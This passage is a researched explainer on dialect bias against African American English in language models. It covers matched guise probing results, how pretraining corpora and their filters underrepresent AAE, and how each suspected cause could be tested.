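# Why language models penalise African American English: training data, human labels and preference tuning

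## What are the dialect penalties, and which stages of training could cause them?

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English that many African Americans speak, some as a first variety and others as a second. Linguists also call it African American Language or African American Vernacular English, and the press in the 1990s called it Ebonics. Scholars usually compare it with Standard American English (SAE), the variety that US schools, offices and publishers treat as the norm. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write by predicting the next word across large amounts of text, most of it from the web. They predict AAE less accurately than SAE and associate its writers with worse traits. The scoring systems that developers use alongside these models also often rate AAE lower.

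It is easier to show that the penalties exist than to find their cause, because a model goes through several stages of training and almost every stage could introduce a penalty.

### A variety with its own grammar

In December 1996 the school board of Oakland, California, decided to take the home language of its Black pupils into account when teaching them SAE. Newspapers around the world ridiculed the idea, but the Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) called AAE "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties" and rejected labels such as "lazy" and "broken English". The linguist Geoffrey Pullum explains the dialect's rules to show this in *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes*. A sentence can be correct in AAE and incorrect in SAE, or the reverse, just as *Londres* is correct in French but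 not in English. Five features of AAE come up often in research on language models.

Habitual "be" marks something that happens regularly. "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, whether or not she is singing now. The *Survey chapter* on AAE in the Atlas of Pidgin and Creole Language Structures shows that this is a rule. "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" is grammatical in AAE, but the same sentence about one particular pool is not, because a single built-in pool stays in one place and its location is not a recurring event. Outsiders often get this wrong. In a 1996 *Washington Post* column that made fun of Ebonics, William Raspberry had an invented cab driver say "I be sayin' hello" while greeting someone. Pullum points out that AAE would have "I'm sayin' hello" there.

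AAE can also leave out the copula, the form of "be" that links a subject to a description, as in "You a genius", an example from University of Washington course slides. Speakers keep the verb in the past tense, after "I", under stress, in the negative and at the end of a phrase, so "what color he is" keeps its "is". Most of these conditions follow from a generalisation that the slides credit to the linguist William Labov, that AAE can drop the verb only where a speaker could also contract it. "She be telling people she eight", an example in the Atlas's *African American English / Uses of the habitual marker*, has both habitual "be" and an absent copula.

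In negative concord, the indefinite words in a negative clause also become negative, as in "I ain't never seen nothin' like it". Standard Italian does this too, as in *Non ha telefonato nessuno*, literally "not has telephoned no one". "Finna" marks the immediate future, as in "I'm finna get lunch", an example reported from Chicago by a reader of the linguists' blog Language Log. It probably comes from "fixing to" or "fitting to". People who do not know the word can misinterpret it. *Black English for Lawyers*, a primer in the *California Law Review*, cites a 2015 police transcript in which "I'm fitna be admitted" (to jail) became "I'm fit to be admitted". The fifth feature is "-in" for "-ing", as in "feelin". Pullum points out that the speaker is replacing one nasal consonant with another, not dropping a sound.

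Some of these features are more specific to AAE than others. *AAL Linguistic Patterns*, from the University of Oregon's resource site on the variety, ORAAL, treats negative concord as the same in AAE as in other vernacular dialects, and "-in" appears in casual English nearly everywhere. According to ORAAL, AAE is set apart by its rich system for marking time and repetition, which includes habitual "be". A model that reacts to "she be telling" is therefore more likely to be reacting to AAE than one that reacts to "feelin", since the latter may only be reacting to informal writing.

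### Three penalties

Most of the current debate starts from one study by Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024). The *Nature* version, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, compared how twelve models respond to AAE and to SAE. The longer preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), has more of the per-model numbers. Together they include an example of each of three penalties, which may have different causes.

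One is the comprehension gap: lower accuracy, or just poorer prediction, when the same content comes in AAE. Researchers often measure prediction with perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words) it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{earlier tokens})\right)$$

and a perplexity of 100 means, roughly, that the model was as unsure at each step as if it were picking among 100 equally likely tokens. The largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, averaged 296 on AAE tweets and 96 on SAE tweets in the preprint. GPT-3.5, a much bigger successor, averaged 268 and 143. Not all of that difference is dialect. Some of the AAE and SAE tweets differ in topic as well, and perplexity on tweets varies wildly from one to the next.

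A covert stereotype is a trait that a model links to the writer, rather than the text, from dialect alone, without any mention of race. An overt stereotype is a trait that it links to a racial group named in the prompt. GPT-4's covert and overt stereotypes were very different. The five adjectives it linked most strongly to writers of AAE were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named Black people, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

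The score penalty is a lower rating that a classifier or a reward model (a model trained on people's preferences to score answers) gives to a text because it is in AAE. A familiar example is a hate-speech detector flagging a harmless AAE post. Hofmann and colleagues cite several earlier studies of this error. It need not involve any judgement of the writer, because the detector may have learned only that posts containing certain words tend to be labelled as hate speech.

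A teacher can understand every word of a pupil's AAE and still think less of the pupil or mark down the essay. Similarly, the larger models in the *Nature* study predicted AAE better than the smaller ones but showed stronger covert stereotypes about its speakers. An explanation of one penalty therefore doesn't necessarily explain the others.

### How matched guise probing works

Covert stereotypes are hard to measure because asking a model for its opinion of Black people reveals only overt ones. Hofmann and colleagues borrowed the matched guise experiment from sociolinguistics, where it dates back to work by Wallace Lambert and colleagues in 1960. People listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and rate the speakers' traits. In the stricter form, one person records both, so the voice cannot explain a difference in the ratings. In one such study of AAE, listeners heard a Black speaker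 give an alibi and rated the speaker as more criminal, less educated and less trustworthy when the alibi was in AAE.

Matched guise probing replaces the listener with a model and the recording with a written text. The researchers put a tweet into a prompt such as "A person who says [tweet] tends to be" and measure the probability that the model gives to each of a list of adjectives as the next word. They then do the same with a tweet in the other dialect. A prompt's exact wording can affect a model unpredictably, so they use nine prompts. The adjectives come from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies in which Americans picked from a list the five words that best described an ethnic group. The researchers kept the 37 of the 84 adjectives that every model could produce as a single token.

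They ran the test in two settings. In the meaning-matched setting, each of 2,019 AAE tweets has an SAE translation. For a given model, prompt and adjective $x$, let $a_i$ be the probability that the model gives to $x$ after the $i$-th AAE text, and $s_i$ the probability that it gives to $x$ after the SAE partner of that text. With $n$ pairs, the association score is

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\log\frac{a_1}{s_1} + \log\frac{a_2}{s_2} + \dots + \log\frac{a_n}{s_n}\right)$$

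A positive score means that the adjective goes more with AAE, and a negative one that it goes more with SAE.

This example uses a pair of texts from the study, with made-up probabilities. The AAE tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and ends "cus they be feelin too real". The SAE version begins "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and ends "because they feel too real". If the model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.0030 after the AAE text and 0.0020 after the SAE text, the ratio is 1.5 and its natural logarithm is 0.41. If "intelligent" gets 0.0010 after the AAE text and 0.0020 after the SAE text, its ratio is 0.5 and the logarithm is −0.69. If "lazy" gets 0.0011 after the AAE text and 0.0010 after the SAE text in a second pair, the logarithm for that pair is 0.10. The score for "lazy" over the two pairs is the average of 0.41 and 0.10, or about 0.25.

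The ratio does not need adjusting even if "lazy" is a more common word than "intelligent". Dividing each probability by the word's baseline probability would divide the top and bottom of the ratio by the same number, leaving it unchanged.

The second setting uses unrelated tweets, a sample of 2,000 from a collection that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues put together in 2016. The AAE texts are tweets that align strongly with African American users and the SAE texts are tweets that align strongly with white users. With no pairs to compare, the formula adds up the probabilities first and takes one logarithm at the end:

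$$q(x) = \log\frac{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_n}{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n}$$

With the invented numbers above, this would be log(0.0041/0.0030), or 0.31, which is slightly higher than 0.25 because texts with large probabilities now count for more. The matched setting isolates the effect of dialect, while the unmatched setting is closer to what would happen if an employer ran applicants' social media posts through a model, since real applicants' posts differ in content as well as dialect.

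Some of the matched pairs differ in more than dialect. One translator turned "I'm finna go to sleep" into "I am finally going to sleep", which is a different claim. Another pair replaces a racial term that the AAE writer used casually with the word "guy", and a model could well respond to that word more than to any grammar. Hofmann and colleagues also tested eight features individually, including habitual "be", "finna", the absent copula, "ain't" and "-in". Each one pushed the models towards the stereotyped adjectives, some much more than others. They also used software to insert AAE grammar into SAE sentences of 10 to 15 words, a test whose results can't be explained by a slur or a bad translation. For GPT-3.5, sentences with at least three AAE features evoked the stereotypes more than twice as strongly as sentences with one (0.174 against 0.072, where the score is the average for the stereotyped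 adjectives minus the average for the others).

### What the twelve models did

The models were four sizes of GPT-2, two of RoBERTa, four of T5, and one version each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The newest is a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so the rates below don't describe the systems in use in late 2026. They are averages for each model family, taken from the preprint's tables.

| Model family | Adjectives most tied to AAE | Convictions, AAE / SAE | Death sentences, AAE / SAE |
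|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy | 67.3% / 63.6% | 39.4% / 29.2% |
| RoBERTa | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy | 72.7% / 60.9% | 33.4% / 30.0% |
| T5 | dirty, ignorant, rude, stupid, lazy | no test | 13.1% / 13.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious | 52.5% / 34.5% | 41.0% / 30.2% |
| GPT-4 | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant | 49.8% / 35.3% | 10.5% / 6.2% |

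"Ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid" were also among the five words that Princeton students most often chose for African Americans in 1933 and in 1951. Hofmann and colleagues measured the overlap with a ranking score that would equal 1 if a model's top five matched the human top five exactly, and that averages 0.162 for adjectives in random order. Every family they could score came closest to the 1933 list. GPT-3.5 reached 0.466 on it, but only 0.230 on the most recent list, from 2012, which is not reliably above chance. (OpenAI's interface showed too few of GPT-4's probabilities for this comparison, and its adjectives in the table rest on a rougher method.)

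The paper's most quoted claim is that these covert stereotypes are more negative than any that researchers have ever recorded in people. This holds on the paper's measure, the average favourability of the top five adjectives. The human lists always included a word like "musical" or "religious", and the models' lists had nothing similar. But the comparison is between students who ticked words on a form, knowing that they were describing a race, and word probabilities after a tweet. The resemblance to the 1933 list seems sturdier and more useful for tracing causes, because it gives information about the content of the bias as well as its direction.

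For GPT-3.5, the stereotyped adjectives scored on average 0.187 higher than the rest. The score is logarithmic, so switching from SAE to AAE made these adjectives about a fifth more likely relative to the others. A user reading one answer at a time would probably never notice the difference, but it could matter a good deal over thousands of decisions.

For jobs, the researchers used prompts about what a person who says the tweet does for a living, and scored 84 occupations. "Psychologist", "professor" and "economist" were most strongly associated with SAE, while "cook", "soldier", "guard", "singer", "musician" and "comedian" were among those most strongly associated with AAE. Nearly all the other occupations also leaned towards SAE, so the average score was −0.046. The more strongly an occupation was associated with AAE, the lower its prestige in a US survey that rates jobs from 1 to 9 (a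 slope of −7.8, explaining 19% of the variation in prestige). Because the scores are small, a typical difference between two occupations corresponds to about 0.4 of a prestige point. The slope was negative in all four model families that the researchers could test, but for GPT-3.5 it was shallow and, according to the preprint's tables, not statistically significant.

Two experiments simulated criminal trials, using tweets that had nothing to do with a crime. In the first, the prompt described a person accused of an unspecified crime, gave a tweet as their only statement, and ended with "He should be" (or "She" or "They"). The researchers compared the probabilities of "acquitted" and "convicted", corrected each for how likely the word was without the statement, and counted the higher one as the verdict. The verdict was "convicted" in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in AAE and 62.1% when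 it was in SAE. In the second experiment, the person had committed first-degree murder and the choice was between life and death. The sentence was death in 27.7% of cases for AAE and 22.8% for SAE.

The smaller version of RoBERTa and one of the T5 models went against the average, giving more death sentences to writers of SAE. The gaps also depended on the setting. With meaning held fixed, the gap was 8.5 percentage points for convictions and 3.0 for death sentences. With unrelated tweets, it was 2.7 points for convictions and 8.5 for death sentences. So dialect alone affected both kinds of verdict, but much of the difference in death sentences may come from what people were tweeting about.

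These results show that dialect by itself changes a model's output about a person, but they don't predict what a court's software would do. The next question is where in training a model could have learned this.

### How a model gets made, and where a bias could get in

Training starts with the pretraining corpus, a huge collection of mostly web text. Hofmann and colleagues name three that developers have used: WebText, C4 and the Pile. The corpus could cause dialect penalties in two ways. It may contain too little AAE for a model to learn from, and it may contain a lot of contempt for people who speak it. The most extreme example Hofmann and colleagues give is "mock Ebonics", parodies of AAE that outsiders post online. Pullum recalls that jokes about the Oakland decision kept coming for more than a year, and a program collecting web pages would have trouble distinguishing a column like Raspberry's,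 which gets the grammar wrong, from real AAE. The amount of AAE in a corpus and the context in which it appears are separate problems, so a developer could fix one without fixing the other.

The next stage is filtering, in which rules or classifiers decide which pages stay. A filter that removes pages containing certain words, or pages that do not resemble edited prose, could remove AAE along with the junk, making it scarcer in the training data. If the filter is a classifier trained on human labels, any bias in those labels also enters at this stage, long before anyone tunes the model on human judgements.

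A tokenizer then cuts the remaining text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build the vocabulary from frequency counts, so common words stay whole and rare ones break into pieces. Hofmann and colleagues had to leave T5 out of their conviction test because "acquitted" and "convicted" are not in its vocabulary. "Finna" could easily be split too if the corpus contains little AAE. This would be more a side effect of scarcity than a separate cause of the penalties, though it could make AAE harder for the model to process at every later stage.

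During pretraining itself, the model predicts the corpus one token at a time and is adjusted after each batch to reduce its errors. No person judges anything at this stage. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant. If the base model already associates habitual "be" with "lazy", the corpus and its filters are the obvious places to look for the cause.

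Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model further on example answers. If nearly all of those are in SAE, the model could learn to treat SAE as part of what makes an answer good. In the next stage, preference tuning, people or sometimes other models compare two answers and choose the better one. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict those choices, and its scores are used to train the main model. This stage could create or preserve a dialect penalty in several ways. The raters may dislike AAE or misread it. The reward model is usually built from a language model, so it may carry over prejudices from its own pretraining. The tuning may also train the main model not to state certain opinions while leaving its associations in place.

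Hofmann and colleagues argue that developers know about overt racism, so their filters and human feedback remove a good deal of it. Few developers have thought about dialect, they say, and the common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of AAE and SAE alike, so covert prejudice in web text passes through both stages into the finished model. This explanation is plausible and fits the large difference between GPT-4's two lists of adjectives, but none of their experiments tests it by altering a corpus or a filter.

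### What each suspected cause predicts

If the penalty comes from the scarcity of AAE in the training data, it should already appear in the base model and shrink as AAE is added to the corpus. Equally rare dialects should be penalised about as much, and within AAE the penalty should be largest for the sentences that the model predicts worst. However, scarcity does not readily explain which words a model associates with AAE. Too few examples of "finna" could explain why a model's predictions of the next word are uncertain, but not why it would assign "lazy" a higher probability than "quiet".

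Stereotypes learned from web text would produce a different pattern. The traits should be specific and recognisable, like those that resemble the stereotypes recorded in 1933, and they should attach to AAE more than to random misspellings or other stigmatised dialects. They should also vary with the corpus. A model that is trained on more text, or learns more from it, could easily have more of these stereotypes. They should be present before any tuning on human feedback, and the *Nature* study provides some evidence that they are. Ten of its twelve models never had such tuning, and nearly all of those ten had the stereotypes (the smallest T5 gave a mixed list, with "faithful" and "loyal" beside "ignorant"). Preference tuning therefore cannot be the original source of covert stereotypes, though it may affect them afterwards.

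Biased human labels are easier to detect, because the bias should show in the labels before any model has learned from them. Two classifiers trained from the same base model on different labels should then score AAE differently, and labels from people who know the dialect should narrow the gap between AAE and SAE scores. The gap could also arise because the AAE posts in a dataset contain more insults or profanity than the SAE posts, and only a comparison of texts with matching content can rule this out. Either way, we can expect these labels to produce a score penalty, but they are little help in predicting how well a model understands AAE.

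Reward models can fail on AAE in two ways that are easily confused. A model may be less accurate on AAE, in which case it should more often pick the wrong answer when both options are in AAE, but not score AAE lower overall. Or it may penalise the dialect itself, in which case the same answer should score lower when rewritten in AAE. If the preference data causes the penalty, reward models that share a base model but were trained on different preference data should show different penalties. If the penalty is inherited from the base model, it should be larger for text to which that model assigns a lower probability.

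Researchers can isolate the effect of tuning on human feedback only by comparing the same model before and after it. If tuning removes the bias, both overt and covert stereotypes would weaken. If it hides the bias, the overt stereotypes would weaken and the covert ones would stay. If it adds bias of its own, the covert ones would grow. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are one such pair, though outsiders cannot check everything OpenAI changed between them.

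Tests like these work best when a researcher changes one thing at a time, because the causes can affect one another. For example, a filter trained on labels that mark AAE as offensive will delete AAE text, and anyone who only counts words in the finished corpus will think AAE was scarce to begin with.

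## How much African American English is in the training data?

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched twelve open pretraining corpora and found that AAE made up less than 0.2% of documents in each. The true share is probably lower, at least in the one corpus where they checked the results by hand, because the standard tool for finding AAE often mislabels other text as AAE.

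A document here is usually the text of one web page, and most come from Common Crawl, a public archive of regular web snapshots. The table shows the corpora that differ most in how their makers chose the text.

| Corpus | Share of documents in AAE | How its makers chose the text |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% | Web pages with little filtering |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% | Web pages that passed a set of rules |
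| C4 before its block list | 0.11% | Web pages that passed a set of rules |
| C4 | 0.07% | The same pages, minus any with a blocked word |
| FineWeb | 0.03% | Web pages that passed a set of rules |
| OpenWebText | 0.03% | Pages linked in popular Reddit posts |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% | Web pages that passed rules and then a quality classifier |
| RedPajama | 0.007% | Mostly web pages, some picked for likeness to pages that Wikipedia cites |
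| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% | FineWeb pages that a classifier rated as educational |

For C4, which Google used to train its T5 models, 0.07% is 280,604 of 365 million pages, or one in 1,300. The figure for RedPajama-v2 is the least certain because the researchers could search only a sample. They put the share between 0.09% and 0.27%, but their raw counts for the sample come to 0.39%.

### How the classifier counts

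All these figures come from a single dialect classifier, introduced in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016), because 365 million pages are too many for people to read. The same project supplied the unrelated tweets that Hofmann and colleagues used.

The researchers trained the classifier on 59.2 million casual tweets sent from known places in the US in 2013. For each tweet, they looked up the census block group it came from, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. This gave them the percentages of Black, white, Hispanic and Asian residents in the places each user tweeted from. These percentages are weak evidence about any one user, but over millions of tweets, words that appear often in Black neighbourhoods and seldom elsewhere are probably related to AAE.

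The software has four categories, one for each group, and sorts every word of every tweet into one of them. It starts with a guess and then goes through the words again and again, moving each one to category $k$ with a probability proportional to

$$\frac{N_{wk} + \beta/V}{N_k + \beta} \times \frac{N_{mk} + \alpha\,\pi_{uk}}{N_m + \alpha}$$

$N_{wk}$ is the number of times the word is currently assigned to category $k$ across all tweets, and $N_k$ is the total number of words in that category. $N_m$ is the number of other words in the tweet, $N_{mk}$ is how many of those are in category $k$, and $\pi_{uk}$ is the group's share of the user's neighbourhood. $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, $\beta$ keeps rare words from getting a probability of zero, and $\alpha$, which the researchers set to 10, controls how much the neighbourhood matters. The left fraction is high if the word is typical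 of the category. The right one is high if many of the tweet's other words are in the category or the group makes up a large share of the neighbourhood. In a tweet of ten words, the neighbourhood counts about as much as the other words. After 300 rounds, the share of a text's words in the African American category serves as the probability that the text is AAE. New text usually has no location, so the software starts by giving the four groups equal weight.

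The African American category picks up real AAE. "Iont" (I don't) is 931 times as likely in that category as outside it, and "talmbout" (talking about) is 810 times as likely. A pronoun followed by "be" and a verb, as in "I be tripping", was 12 times as common in tweets by users with a strongly African American vocabulary as in tweets by their white counterparts.

The software counts single words and ignores their order. "She be telling people she eight" has two of the best-known features of AAE grammar but no unusual words, so nothing in it would raise the score much. The software could easily miss a page of AAE in conventional spelling. The tweets averaged about 9 words and the pages in C4 average more than 400, so a few comments in AAE under an article in SAE would hardly change the page's score. Any page full of words that were popular with Black Twitter users in 2013 will also score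 high, even if it isn't in AAE.

### What AAE speakers found in the flagged pages

Deas and colleagues had three AAE speakers with training in linguistics or computational linguistics read 1,054 of the texts the classifier had picked out of C4. The readers judged whether any part of each text had features or terms associated with AAE, which is a lenient test. They agreed with one another fairly well, and they found no such features or terms in most of the texts. The last column below multiplies the number of pages by the share that the readers confirmed.

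| Classifier's probability of AAE | Pages in C4 | Share with AAE features | Pages with AAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% | 18,743 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% | 4,687 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% | 1,585 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% | 285 |
| 0.9 and above | 120 | 23.0% | 28 |
| All of these | 60,204 | 42.1% | 25,328 |

The readers confirmed the fewest pages as AAE where the classifier gave the highest probability, because the classifier works by counting words. Someone writing real AAE also uses words like "the", "and" and "people", which pull the score towards the middle. Many of the false positives were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which have no such words to lower their scores.

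The table covers only 60,204 of the 280,604 pages. On the other 220,400, AAE was the most likely of the four categories but had a probability below one half. If the 42.1% rate also holds for those pages, C4 has about 118,000 pages with some AAE, which is 0.03% of the corpus, or one page in 3,100. If none of the 220,400 has any AAE, the share drops to 0.007%. The higher estimate seems more realistic, because the confirmation rate rose as the classifier's probability fell. But it depends heavily on the top row, where the readers saw only about a hundred texts, so the confirmation rate could easily be off by ten percentage points in either direction.

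These corrections can only lower the estimate, because the readers saw none of the pages that the classifier had passed over. The number of AAE pages it missed is therefore unknown. Even so, 0.03% is a better estimate for C4 than 0.07%. The share of natural AAE is smaller still, since about half of the confirmed texts did not read as if a native speaker had written them. An earlier study of C4 also found 0.07%, but it used the same classifier and would have made the same mistakes.

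### What would a fair share be?

US demographics are a poor benchmark for how much AAE to expect in training data. Deas and colleagues use them to call AAE underrepresented, and because about one American in eight is Black, the shortfall by that measure is enormous. But many African Americans do not speak AAE, and the variety has been mostly spoken rather than written. Its speakers often switch to SAE when they write, especially for a company website or a news article. Only about half of C4's pages are hosted in the US, and the website that contributes the most text is Google Patents, where nobody would expect to find AAE even if the pages were selected fairly.

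Casual writing is a better comparison. Of the 59.2 million tweets that Blodgett and colleagues started from, 830,000 came from users with at least 80% of their words in the African American category. That is 1.4%, about 18 times the uncorrected share in C4, and by a stricter standard. The tweets are old and the researchers kept only conversational ones, so 1.4% is not a suitable target for a corpus that also includes encyclopedias and patents. But it suggests that people were already writing a lot of AAE online when developers began building these corpora, and that most of it was not included.

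### How filters remove it

The best-documented loss comes from C4's block list. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs how Google's researchers made the corpus from a single snapshot of Common Crawl. The researchers kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, and only pages that had at least five sentences and that language-detection software rated as English with 99% confidence. They then deleted every page with even one word from an online "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", originally compiled to keep a search engine's autocomplete suggestions clean.

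The block list removed 42% of the pages in AAE and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. It includes "sex" and a form of a racial slur that many Black speakers use among themselves without hostility. Much of what it removed was harmless. Only 31% of a sample of the deleted pages fell into groups that were mainly sexual, and others dealt with medicine, law or politics. Dodge and colleagues advised developers to stop using block lists on web text.

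The block list also changed which kind of AAE remained in the data. Deas and colleagues used a separate tool to detect 17 grammatical features, and all 17 were rarer after filtering. The absent copula, as in "he running", declined most, from the most common feature to a far less prominent one. The list doesn't target grammar, so the likely explanation is that people drop the copula in the same informal writing in which they swear. Deas and colleagues suggest that the filter may therefore affect some speakers, such as Southern or working-class ones, more than others. Inverted negatives ("ain't nobody") and plurals without "-s" were extremely rare even before filtering, though both are common in speech.

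Some AAE may disappear earlier, when software checks whether a page is in English. In 2016 Blodgett and colleagues found that a popular open-source tool classed 13.2% of tweets by users with a strongly African American vocabulary as some other language, compared with 7.6% for white-aligned users. They read 300 tweets that neither this tool nor Twitter's own had recognised as English, and only three were clearly in another language. Web pages give such software more text to work with than tweets do. *Dolma* (2024) describes an open corpus whose filter required a score of only 50% for English and correctly kept every document in a test collection from nine countries. But that test compared national varieties, so it doesn't show how the filter treats AAE, or what happens at C4's much stricter 99% threshold.

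Newer corpora rely more on quality classifiers, which score a page by its resemblance to text that the developer considers good. OpenAI used one for GPT-3, a simple statistical model trained to tell random web pages apart from Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt it from the published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from US high-school newspapers. Articles from schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores, even though the classifier had no data on where the articles came from.

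The individual effects were small. A doubling of local home values was associated with a rise of one percentage point in the average score, and all the school and neighbourhood factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Topic mattered much more, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the election scoring 35 points above those about food. Articles containing "I", "we" or "you" scored five points lower, which may be the most relevant finding for AAE, since people write it mainly when they are talking to each other. News from unreliable outlets scored as well as news from reliable ones, so the scores had little to do with other ideas of quality. But student newspapers are mostly in SAE, so the study shows a preference for a certain register and background, and extending that result to dialect is an inference.

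Deas and colleagues directly tested 16 filters, including language filters, toxicity filters and quality classifiers. From RedPajama-v2, they took pages that the dialect classifier gave at least a 0.8 probability of being AAE, and an equal number that it gave at least a 0.8 probability of being white-aligned English. They then compared each filter's average scores for the two groups. Thirteen of the filters scored the AAE pages lower, so they would be more likely to remove them. Oddly, two of the three exceptions use Wikipedia as their model of good text.

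The 13-out-of-16 result is weaker evidence against the filters than it sounds. In C4, the AAE speakers found AAE features in fewer than a third of the pages that scored above 0.8. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the supposed AAE in this test was lists of search terms and other junk, which a filter should reject. The AAE pages were also about a third shorter on average, and length alone can change a quality score. In the high-school newspapers, doubling an article's length added nine points, while in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), a classifier trained on different examples of good text favoured shorter passages. The direction of the result is believable given what else is known about these filters, but we can't tell from this test how much of the gap comes from dialect.

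### Filters or sources?

A developer who wants more AAE in a corpus needs to know whether the filters are removing it or it was never on the web. Deas and colleagues ran the same 16 filters on AAE tweets, hip hop lyrics, and conversation transcribed from interviews in the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL). Eleven of the filters were more likely to keep the conversation than the tweets or the lyrics. There was no SAE conversation for comparison, so this doesn't show that the filters are unbiased. But it does mean that transcripts of everyday spoken AAE in ordinary spelling would be more likely to pass the filters than the AAE that people post online.

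Hardly any African American English (AAE) is on the web. According to *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026), the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL) contains about 159.5 hours of speech from 222 main speakers. At 150 words a minute, that is about 1.4 million words, while C4 has 156 billion tokens. The AAE that is on the web seems to be scattered across obscure sites. When researchers looked up the addresses of C4's AAE pages in a list of 99,015 popular websites, only 5% matched.

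They conclude that sources may matter more than filters. That looks right for C4, where AAE would have made up only 0.11% of the corpus without the block list, instead of 0.07%. AAE makes up only 0.18% of RedPajama-v2, which was hardly filtered.

The case for blaming sources is much weaker for corpora that use a quality classifier. The web supplies little AAE to begin with, but a strict quality classifier then removes most of it. FineWeb-Edu is a selection from FineWeb, and its share of AAE is about 30 times lower. DCLM-Baseline comes from a pipeline that imitates RefinedWeb's and then adds a quality classifier, and it has about a twelfth of RefinedWeb's share. Part of each drop must come from removing junk that the dialect classifier had mistaken for AAE. But even if only 42% of the supposed AAE in FineWeb was real, as in C4, and all of it in FineWeb-Edu is, the real share still fell more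 than tenfold. The filter may not be reacting to dialect as such, since a filter for educational text would presumably discard chatty SAE as well.

### Commercial models and newer corpora

The corpora discussed so far are public, but those behind commercial models are closed, and developers have disclosed little about the languages in them and nothing about dialect. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) collects some of the documented figures, which put English at about 93% of the training data for GPT-3 and roughly 90% for Llama 2 and Claude 2. Outsiders can't tell whether commercial corpora contain more or less AAE than the open ones. They could contain less if their developers filter more heavily, or a good deal more if their developers transcribe podcasts and videos on a large scale, since that would capture the kind of spoken AAE that Common Crawl lacks.

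Nayeem and Rafiei also audited six open corpora and found that American forms outnumber British ones in all of them, but their audit did not cover AAE. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (November 2026) still relies on the 2025 count as evidence that AAE is scarce in training data. Dolma 3, the open corpus described in *Olmo 3* (2025), is the obvious candidate for a new count. Its developers sort the web pages into 480 groups by topic and quality score before deciding how much of each group to use, so a researcher could see which quality tiers the AAE falls into and how much of it the final selection leaves out.

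Quality classifiers have become standard, and recent work confirms that they respond to style as well as content. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier, on a scale from 0 to 5, rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and two classifiers from Nvidia's Nemotron-CC corpus responded more strongly. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted. None of the pages was chosen for its dialect, but rewriting a page of AAE as Wikipedia prose would turn it into SAE, so a classifier that gives higher scores to Wikipedia's style will tend to give higher scores to SAE.

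Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) make a new argument for filtering less in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They trained models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better with filtered text. Models with at least 330 million parameters, given enough training, did best with the unfiltered sample, including the roughly 98% of the text that DCLM-Baseline's filters would have discarded. If that held at full scale, developers would have a reason besides fairness to keep AAE. But Mohri and colleagues estimate that skipping the filters on the whole archive might help only from about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, far more than any training run has used so far. They also measured success by how well the models predicted C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of machine-written texts, so how much better such a model would get at AAE is unknown.

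## Does scarcity in the training data explain the penalties?

Scarcity can explain why models predict AAE less accurately than SAE, and probably some of the mistakes they make on questions written in AAE. It explains the stereotypes poorly, and the lower scores at most indirectly.

Scarcity in the training data may lead to the penalties through a series of steps. Because AAE is rare in the data, a tokenizer would split more of its words. The model would then have to process the same message as more tokens, which it has had less training in predicting. As a result, it would represent a question written in AAE less accurately when trying to solve it. Researchers have found a gap between AAE and SAE at each of these steps, but this doesn't show that one gap causes the next, and some of the evidence suggests otherwise.

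### How much worse do models do on questions in AAE?

The most careful test so far is ReDial, a set of 1,216 reasoning problems, each written in both SAE and AAE. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*. They took problems from seven well-known benchmarks and hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite them, keeping every number, name and condition. Other AAE speakers checked that the rewrites sounded natural, and people who don't speak AAE checked that no information was missing. The problems cover short Python programs, school maths, logic, and planning tasks about how long a set of steps will take when some can run at the same time. All of them have known answers, so nobody has to judge the quality of a response.

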